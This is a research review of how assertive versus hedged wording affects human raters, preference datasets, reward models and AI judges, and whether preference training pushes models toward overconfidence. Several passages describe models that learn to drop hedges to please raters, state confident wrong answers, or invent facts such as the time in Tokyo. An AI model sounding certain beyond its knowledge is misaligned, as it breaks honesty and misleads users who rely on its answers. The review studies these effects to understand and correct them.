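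The authors also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each answer. Hosking says they took the time to check carefully because they had a "vested interest in the study". They may also have checked assertive answers more suspiciously. That could have exaggerated the difference, though only a large bias would explain all of it.

A more serious problem is that the hidden instructions changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious version claimed not to know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The assertive version gave a sloe gin recipe, but a different one from the baseline version. Cautious answers were also generally shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and Hosking and colleagues suggest this is why they found fewer errors in them. Raters may simply have found these shorter answers easier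 to check. The experiment therefore can't show how raters would judge the same false sentence in two different tones.

### Why assertive answers also score higher

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Differences in assertiveness therefore account statistically for a little under half of the variation in quality scores (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raises the score. Raters may like the tone, but they may also perceive a good answer as more assertive because it is clear and specific. A third factor, such as the model's knowledge, could also affect both, since a model that doesn't know how to make sloe gin will produce a hesitant and useless answer.

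The wording of the scale adds to the difficulty because raters gave a single rating for "how assertive and persuasive" an answer was. A product description, one of the three tasks, is meant to persuade, so a better one should score higher on this scale even if tone has no effect on quality ratings.

The hidden instructions provide some evidence of causation, because the researchers chose which answers would be cautious and which assertive. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. But the instructions also changed the content, so the answers' tone may not have caused these differences. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, the one model trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence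 that such training increases assertiveness.

### A test that changed only the wording

No one seems to have directly replicated Hosking and colleagues' study with stronger models from 2025 or 2026. The models they used are several generations old, and current models make different mistakes, so the study's exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

The closest follow-up, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), fixes some of the other problems. The researchers showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's step-by-step explanation, and the model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. To vary the confidence, they changed only the words that expressed certainty, using "might" and "possibly"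 in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one, and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average.

| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced how often people reported an error. The effect was much smaller than in the earlier experiment, where people flagged errors six times more often in cautious answers than in assertive ones. The task may explain the difference, since participants judged moral reasoning instead of facts they could look up. Changes in content and length may also have caused much of the earlier gap.

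The effect of confident wording on detecting real errors is also uncertain. People reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations and, on average, in about 58% of the flawed ones. The three rates in the table average 46%, so they probably cover both sound and flawed explanations. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms and also hidden some errors.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny but leaves trust largely unchanged. However, an effect on trust might have been too small to detect. Among participants who saw a flawed explanation, those who reported an error rated their trust 1.13 points lower than those who didn't (1.99 versus 3.12). If noticing an error causes that whole difference, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of people who notice one should raise average trust by about 0.11 points. The observed difference between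 hedged and confident explanations was 0.14 points.

People also reported errors when they disliked the conclusion. When an explanation was sound, 4% of participants reported an error if its verdict matched the benchmark's label, and 27% did if it didn't. As with the misplaced answers in the earlier study, an unfavorable overall judgment led people to report specific errors that weren't there.

### Other features that hide errors

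Assertive wording is one of several things that can make a wrong answer look reliable. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized errors less well as answers became more plausible and fluent. Detailed explanations had a similar effect among programmers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers.

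Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with answers written by people. Each had 20 minutes to work through as many of eight questions as possible, and they got through five on average. They could run the code and search the web but couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. In an automated comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than people did, but there was no significant difference in words of certainty, such as "always". ChatGPT's answers therefore sounded sure mainly because they contained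 fewer hedges, which fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that readers treat plain statements as confident.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if correctness had no influence on participants' choices. The sample is too small to show that participants favored wrong answers, but their preference for ChatGPT's answer wasn't a sign that it was right.

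Citations can mislead people too. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes by users who compared answers from AI systems that search the web. The researchers split the answers into claims and recorded whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Users preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

Votes alone can't show that citations caused the preference, since answers with more citations may also be better in other ways. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment with a representative US sample, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations and found that even random citations increased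 trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found that the citations were useless or because they were already suspicious.

Raters can see at once that an answer cites sources or sounds confident, but they need time to check whether either is justified. If they vote without checking, a reward model trained on their votes could learn to score answers higher for having more citations, whether or not the citations support the claims.

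### Missing an error or giving it little weight

Asking raters only about accuracy helps to separate the two failures, because they then have nothing to weigh it against. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* with answers to 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write correct answers and answers with deliberate errors, each in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

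Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd raters and 20 people with at least a master's degree. They call the second group experts, though its members were not experts in the subjects of the questions. Both groups compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and work like the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

| Type of answer | Elo rating from crowd raters | Elo rating from experts |
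|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Under the Elo formula, crowd raters would prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Experts would prefer the short correct answer about 69% of the time. The crowd raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and valued the extra detail more.

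When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, crowd raters gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, so they were mostly missing the errors. Experts did distinguish the two, and their accuracy ratings closely followed their overall ratings, which suggests that they noticed the errors and cared about them. The experiment varied the errors but not the assertiveness, so it shows that crowd raters can miss glaring errors even when the tone isn't especially confident.

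Wu and Aji did find that GPT-4, used as a judge, clearly underweighted errors it had noticed. It sometimes pointed out factual errors in a long answer and still ranked that answer above a short correct one. Evidence of the same behavior in people is weaker. In Kabir and colleagues' study, 10 of the 12 programmers named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier work in which people's judgments of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgments of its overall quality. That agreement could mean that people gave heavy weight to the errors they noticed, or that they assumed the answers they liked were correct, as the misplaced answers suggest.

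Experts and crowd raters also give different reasons for their choices. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers. They then analyzed 50 of the specialists' written explanations and 50 by crowd raters from an earlier OpenAI project. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd raters 20 times. Specialists also cited completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for crowd raters, who more often cited conciseness and specific detail.

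The two groups judged different questions and models, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. The crowd raters also had source documents to check claims against. These raters might have mentioned accuracy less often because they cared less about it, but Xu and colleagues point out that accuracy is harder for non-specialists to judge than conciseness. The specialists took 15 to 30 minutes per question, at least five times as long as the raters in the experiment on assertiveness typically had.

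Some raters may notice an error and not report it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system had a weak tendency to underreport errors to save work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The motive to save work was probably weaker in the study by Hosking and colleagues, where marking an error took only a click. But raters still had to search for errors, and a confident answer gives them less reason to do so.

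## Whether raters reward certainty or punish hedging

Raters miss more errors in assertive answers and tend to score those answers higher. They might give higher scores because they like emphatic certainty, such as "I'm certain", or because they dislike expressed doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Researchers often treat these two preferences as a single bias, but a model would learn different habits from each.

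### What each preference would teach a model

Suppose a model's best guess for the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. It can state this plainly, add a strengthener or add a hedge. The table shows which wording raters would favor under each of four possible preferences.

| Raters' preference | Strengthened or plain | Plain or hedged | What a trained model would tend to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| They like emphatic certainty | Strengthened | No difference | I'm certain the capital is Luganville. |
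| They dislike doubt | No difference | Plain | The capital is Luganville. |
| Both | Strengthened | Plain | I'm certain the capital is Luganville. |
| They dislike any comment on confidence | Plain | Plain | The capital is Luganville. |

Raters with any of the first three preferences would choose a strengthened answer over a hedged one, so an experiment that compares only these two wordings can't distinguish the three preferences. It also has to include plain statements, as Zhou and colleagues' experiment did.

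### Hedges and strengtheners in preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two from OpenAI contained comparisons of answers and of summaries. One from Anthropic contained conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth was a synthetic set of instructions and replies.

The researchers expected to find more strengtheners in the texts raters chose, but found slightly fewer. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, while hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Both differences were statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

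Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. The lack of a bias toward certainty is well supported, since nothing in these figures suggests that raters like "I'm certain". The bias against uncertainty is less secure. Raters preferred plain texts to strengthened ones by 9%, the same margin by which they preferred plain texts to hedged ones, and those two results alone would also fit a dislike of any comment on confidence. Only the 8% gap between hedged and strengthened texts indicates a particular dislike of doubt.

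The three gaps also don't fit together well. If each wording had a fixed reward, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the reward for plain texts about 0.18 above that for strengthened texts, and the reward for strengthened texts about 0.16 above that for hedged ones. Plain texts would then be about 0.34 above hedged ones, and raters would choose hedged texts about 17% less often than plain ones, not the observed 9%. Chance could explain the mismatch, but the texts probably also differed in more than their wording.

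These effects are all small. In 10,000 pairs, 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected ones would contain a hedge. If no pair had a hedge in both texts, hedged texts won 47% of their comparisons. The same calculation gives 48% for strengthened texts.

### The same order in a reward model and in trained models

The OpenAssistant reward model favored plain text over hedged text much more strongly than raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies that contained only an opening, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.88 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time. Raters had chosen plain texts over hedged ones about 54.5% of the time.

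The reward model may score complete answers differently. Its training data probably contained few replies that stop before giving the answer, so its scores for such replies could be erratic. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem in their test by putting a full answer after each opening.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether RLHF changes how models write by comparing three versions of GPT-3: the base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions and a version trained with RLHF. They also compared Meta's Llama 2 models before and after fine-tuning and RLHF. The versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners, and those with RLHF did the opposite.

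They then asked nine chat models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. The other 48 prompts asked the models to explain their reasoning, state their certainty or do both. Across these, an average of 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. The models therefore used plain statements by default and, with the other prompts, strengtheners more often than hedges, which matches the order in which the reward model ranked the three wordings.

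The match doesn't prove that raters caused the pattern. OpenAI and Meta trained their models on their own preference data, which may differ from the four datasets. The Llama 2 comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier fine-tuning. The GPT-3 comparison is better evidence, because the fine-tuned version still favored hedges. The smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Anthropic's Claude, were exceptions to the pattern and used more hedges than strengtheners. Hosking and colleagues reached a similar but equally preliminary conclusion about assertiveness in Llama 2.

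The models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, but a later example shows the same default. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer.

### Why a plain statement is enough to mislead

A preference for plain statements can do harm even though a model that follows it doesn't boast. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain openings 86% of the time, almost as often as on strengthened ones (89%) and far more often than on hedged ones (10%). A model that drops its hedges will therefore sound about as sure to readers as one that says "I'm certain", and a developer won't find the problem by searching its answers for emphatic phrases.

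Reliance on hedged answers varied widely around the average. Many of the openings combined two expressions of doubt, and only 4% of participants relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figure was 16% for "maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I believe it's". With only 25 participants, each accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. But some mild hedges clearly leave many readers willing to rely on an answer.

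Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when readers learn whether the AI agent, called Marvin, was right. Groups of 25 new participants each played 50 rounds of a quiz about capital cities that few people know. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying.

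| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

A third group saw strengtheners only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole game. Needless hedges hurt participants' decisions more than confident errors did at first, but participants recovered once Marvin's wording became reliable. Those who had seen confident errors didn't fully recover within 30 rounds. They also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more often, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Raters who push a model from needless hedging toward confident errors may therefore replace a short-lived harm with a more lasting one. This experiment used strengtheners,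 so applying its results to plain statements relies on the finding that readers treat the two alike.

### Other explanations for the small gap

The gap in the preference datasets may exist partly because the hedged answers were worse. Suppose strengthened answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, as in the MMLU test, and each rater compared one of each kind. In 36% of pairs, only the strengthened answer would be right (0.53 × 0.68), and in 15%, only the hedged one would be (0.32 × 0.47). A rater who ignored tone and always recognized the right answer would choose the strengthened one 21 percentage points more often.

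The observed gap was about 8 points. Raters with no dislike of hedges or any other bias could produce a gap this size by recognizing the right answer in 38% of the pairs where only one was right, and choosing at random otherwise. This calculation doesn't apply to all the data, because summaries and conversations often have no single right answer.

Problems with the word lists could raise or lower the figure. Zhou and colleagues built their lists from the models' multiple-choice answers and refined them until more than 90% of the matches in a sample were correct. They warn that other kinds of text may need different lists. For example, "it is possible" was one of the most common hedges in the quiz answers, but "it is possible to renew a passport online" expresses no doubt. "I know" usually signals certainty in a quiz answer, but "as far as I know" is a hedge.

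*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of terms to detect confidence and doubt. The program ignores a match if a word such as "not" appears within the three tokens before it, so it counts "not clearly" as neither confidence nor doubt. It also counts every "could" as doubt, which works for the moral explanations in that study but would fail on "you could take the bus".

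Random errors of this kind make a real preference look smaller. If half of the texts flagged as hedged contained no real hedge and won half of their comparisons, a 47% win rate for the whole group would mean that the truly hedged texts won only 44%. Other errors exaggerate the preference. For example, the list includes "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which often introduce a refusal, and raters who reject a non-answer may have no objection to hedged answers.

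The most common hedge in the quiz answers was "I'm not sure", and most of the others also describe the speaker's own doubt. Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked down advisers who said they were "not sure" but not those who gave ranges or probabilities. We can therefore learn little from the datasets about how raters treat an answer that gives a range or identifies a gap in the evidence.

Finally, the labels in the synthetic dataset aren't human choices. Zhou and colleagues report one set of figures for all four datasets, so it isn't clear how much the synthetic one contributed to them.

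### What later audits found

Newer methods don't need a word list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, the researchers turned both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network to break these differences into 32 features, and a language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

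The table shows the features that concern doubt or certainty. Arena is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two unnamed models. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The Reddit data are comments written by people and ranked by votes.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
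| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on personal preferences and circumstances | +1 |
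| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

Most of the large effects involve answers that express doubt instead of providing content. The Anthropic feature combines uncertainty with deflection, and one of the PKU-SafeRLHF features combines hedging with refusal. Arena users disliked outright refusals even more (−31 points), and some of the noncommittal answers they rejected may have been partial refusals. In these estimates, Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for the other features.

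The two features closest to hedging within a substantive answer had little effect. Community Alignment raters hardly reacted to answers that depended on circumstances. In PKU-SafeRLHF, tentative language was associated with a slight advantage, but probably not a statistically significant one, since only seven of the dataset's 16 features were significant and ten had larger effects than tentative language. Raters may therefore object mainly to responses that express doubt instead of answering, and much less to answers that include some doubt.

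PRISM raters marked down both definite opinions and expressions of uncertainty. The dataset focuses on controversial subjects such as abortion and religion, where raters preferred neutral, informative answers. Neither a general taste for certainty nor a simple dislike of doubt can explain this pattern.

Training a model on raters' dislike of empty answers could cause harm even if that dislike is justified. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on the Anthropic data may learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to answer when it can. "I don't know" and "I think it's Port Vila, but check" have similar wording, so a reward model that learns to penalize the first may also penalize the second.

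Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured users' liking for certainty and dislike of doubt separately. For each of 10,000 Arena comparisons, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which answer showed more of a given trait, or whether the trait applied at all. They then compared these labels with users' votes. Their measure, strength, is Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, from −1 to 1) multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applied.

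Answers that made more confident statements had a strength of +0.10, and answers that acknowledged limits or uncertainty more had −0.05. The positive score for confidence can be consistent with the finding that raters don't favor certainty, because users who merely disliked hedges would also produce it. Gemini only judged which of two answers was more confident, and a plain answer is more confident than a hedged one.

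The two scores don't show which preference is stronger either, because each score also depends on how often the trait applies. Suppose one answer was more confident in half of the pairs, but the answers differed in acknowledged uncertainty in only a tenth. A confidence score of +0.10 would then mean that users chose the more confident answer in 60% of the pairs where confidence differed. An uncertainty score of −0.05 would mean that they chose the answer acknowledging more uncertainty in only 25% of such pairs, which is a much stronger preference despite the smaller score.

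Gemini also tended to label the more confident answer as the more factually correct one, and correctness had a strength of +0.11, so users may have been voting for correct answers that happened to sound confident. But Gemini's correctness labels are weak evidence, since they matched human labels only 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its confidence labels matched 84% of the time, but even people found confidence hard to judge. Two of the researchers labeled 101 comparisons and, where both thought confidence was relevant, agreed on the more confident answer only 67% of the time.

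Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment and found a feature that contrasts concrete, measurable processes with flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". Human raters leaned toward flexibility and uncertainty, while all three AI judges leaned the other way. The result shows that raters don't object to uncertainty as a subject, but it doesn't show that they accept doubt about a claim, because an answer can confidently advise someone to embrace uncertainty in life.

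### Experts, cultures and languages

Expert raters seem to share these preferences, though more weakly. Findeis and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Both groups favored the same traits, but the preference for longer answers, for example, had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Confidence wasn't among the five traits on which the groups differed most. The fifth of those had a range of 0.06, so experts and non-experts can't have differed by more than that on confidence. The comparison doesn't separate confident answers that were right from those that were wrong, so it doesn't show that experts accept confident errors as readily as non-experts do.

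Much less is known about the effects of culture and language. The participants in the reliance experiment all lived in the United States, and the word lists cover only English. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations, and Findeis and colleagues used only English conversations from Arena. In the Community Alignment data, the effects of several features varied with raters' country, age, education, gender or politics, but the feature for answers that depend on circumstances wasn't one of them. Raters in different countries differed over cautious advice that respects authority, but advising caution is different from expressing doubt about whether a claim is true.

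*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the study of reliance to other languages. The researchers asked ten people per language to write expressions of certainty and uncertainty, and used these to prompt models. Three people per language then classified how strong the models' expressions were, but their agreement with each other was only fair to moderate. The study covers what models write and how much people rely on it, so it doesn't show whether raters in those languages would mark down a hedged answer.

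### A stronger claim than the data support

Some papers present the bias as settled. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF rewards models for seeming sincere instead of for having evidence, and says that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty. The paper has no rating data of its own. Its sample conversations, in which a chatbot invents the time in Tokyo and writes code for a library that doesn't exist, show that a model can assert things it doesn't know, but not what raters prefer.

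DeVilling also writes that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. That paper offers indirect support at best, because it had people compare summaries of text and didn't test confident errors against hedged truths. DeVilling then cites a study in which evaluators preferred chatbots' answers to physicians'. As DeVilling acknowledges, that study didn't independently assess accuracy, so it can't show that evaluators chose confident errors either.

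A careful paper by Movva and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. They say their result supports earlier findings that training on Anthropic's dataset increases overconfidence, and they cite Zhou and colleagues. But Zhou and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of training on this dataset. They searched it and three other datasets for hedges and strengtheners, and separately compared models that companies had already trained.

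None of these audits tests DeVilling's claim about confident wrong answers and hedged correct ones. Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might otherwise dominate the choices. Zhou et al. didn't record which texts in the preference datasets were correct. Findeis et al. measured correctness, but their labels were only moderately better than chance.

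## How reward models and AI judges treat hedged answers

In the preference datasets, raters chose hedged texts only slightly less often than plain ones. This weak preference matters more once a reward model learns it, because the reward model penalizes hedging in every answer the assistant produces during training, while a human rater may react to a hedge in one answer and overlook it in the next.

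Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of human raters. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes using these judges' comparisons to evaluate models and to provide feedback for training. If an AI judge marks down hedged answers, a reward model trained on its choices can learn to do the same, even if no human rater objected to hedging.

### Confidence scores attached to the same answer

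Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer an answer simply because it claims more confidence. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3.

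| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected answer, no scores | The chosen answer usually won |
| Chosen answer with a low score against rejected answer with a high score | The rejected answer won much more often than without scores |
| Same chosen answer with a high and a low score | The high score won |
| Same rejected answer with a high and a low score | The high score won |

The main test covered the reward model ArmoRM and the assistant Tulu 2 DPO, whose implicit reward can also rank answers. Leng and colleagues then tested more reward models, and all favored high scores to some degree. The preference was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction and attached only the scores, so the instruction probably caused part of the effect.

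Favoring a high confidence score on a chosen answer may be reasonable, since a rater who values truth should also prefer a confident right answer to a hesitant one. The result for rejected answers is more worrying, but "rejected" only means worse than the alternative. In one example, the rejected answer to a question about detailing a car recommends washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing it. None of this advice is plainly false, so a confidence score of 2 isn't obviously more fitting than a 9.

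### Hedged answers to questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. Their four question sets covered school mathematics, the academic subjects in MMLU, trivia with plausible wrong answers, and a mixture of reasoning tasks from BigBench. They tested five reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained with the same procedure, starting from different language models. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

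The table gives simple averages over the four question sets. The first column of percentages is the second column plus the reported loss.

| Reward model | Plain right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Loss from hedging (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
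| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |

All five models rated plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model rated a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged right one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues wrote, rated the plain wrong answer higher in 73.5% of the mathematics comparisons.

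Reward models' preference for plain wording barely depended on whether they could recognize the right answer, though that might be a reasonable basis for it. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of an answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the right answer first, and 98.6% when it hadn't. The AllenAI model distinguished these cases better on trivia, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. On those questions it also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 63% of the time, and this was the only one of the 20 combinations where a model usually did so. A reward model can treat hedges differently depending on whether it can identify the right answer, though the AllenAI model did this much less on the other question sets.

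Hedging hurt the DeBERTa model least, but the model chose between right and wrong answers no better than chance. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAssistant's reward model almost always favored plain openings when replies stopped before the answer. With complete wrong answers, the DeBERTa model favored the plain version only about two thirds of the time. If both studies tested the same version of OpenAssistant's model, the incomplete replies greatly exaggerated its bias against hedges.

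Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to right answers. They measured how closely each model's preferred label correlated with the model's ability to pick out the right answer. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The main test used only one hedge, which expresses self-doubt. The models might react differently to a range or to a hedge that identifies a gap in the evidence.

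### AI judges with and without an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests AI judges in two ways. In single scoring, the judge was given a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. Each of the 2,000 candidates had a plain, a strengthened and a hedged version. In the comparison test, the judge was given 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had to pick the correct response without a reference answer. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because AI judges can favor a response for its position.

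The single-scoring columns below cover the 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

| AI judge | Single scoring: plain answers accepted | Single scoring: hedged answers accepted | Comparison: accuracy, both plain | Comparison: accuracy, correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
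| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Even with the reference answer, GPT-4o rejected an additional 19% of the correct answers when they were hedged. Strengtheners usually reduced acceptance less than hedges did, so most judges favored plain answers, then strengthened ones, then hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in human preference data. In most cases, judges also rejected wrong answers more often when they were hedged, which made some judges look better at detecting errors when they were actually penalizing hedging.

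Part of the penalty may be a reaction to particular phrases. Lee and colleagues took their hedges from the list by Zhou and colleagues, and a judge could mistake some of the hedges on that list for refusals.

Nine people judged 100 of the same items, three for each wording. They were 87.3% accurate on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that people aren't biased against hedges, but the result supports only the claim that people can ignore hedges when they have an answer key and are asked only about correctness. Raters in preference annotation usually have no key and must say which answer is better.

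Lee and colleagues also tested whether hedges can change which model an AI judge ranks higher. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither used hedges. It won only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the stronger model's original advantage was 0.35, and the hedges lowered its score by 1.57, more than four times as much. All five judges are old, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

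### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether AI judges penalize hedges in several languages. They began with a pilot of five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each in an assertive and a hedged version, which made 80 items. GPT-4o-mini scored them one at a time against a reference answer. It accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones.

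Datta and Baitalik inspected the errors behind this apparently large bias and found that some of the Hindi wording in the sentence templates was unnatural or ambiguous enough for a judge to misread. They simplified the templates, added quality checks and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions, or 5,120 items.

The penalty then disappeared. GPT-4o-mini judged 99.8% of both assertive and hedged items correctly, and it accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten remaining errors came from one question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon".

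The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, and its gap was 19 acceptances against 12. The final benchmark also had many new questions, so better templates may not explain the whole change. But the final result is clear enough to show that the pilot was misleading.

Datta and Baitalik also asked the judge to compare pairs of answers and choose the more correct one or declare a tie. They randomized the order of the answers.

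| Pair (1,280 comparisons each) | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Assertive and incorrect against hedged and correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

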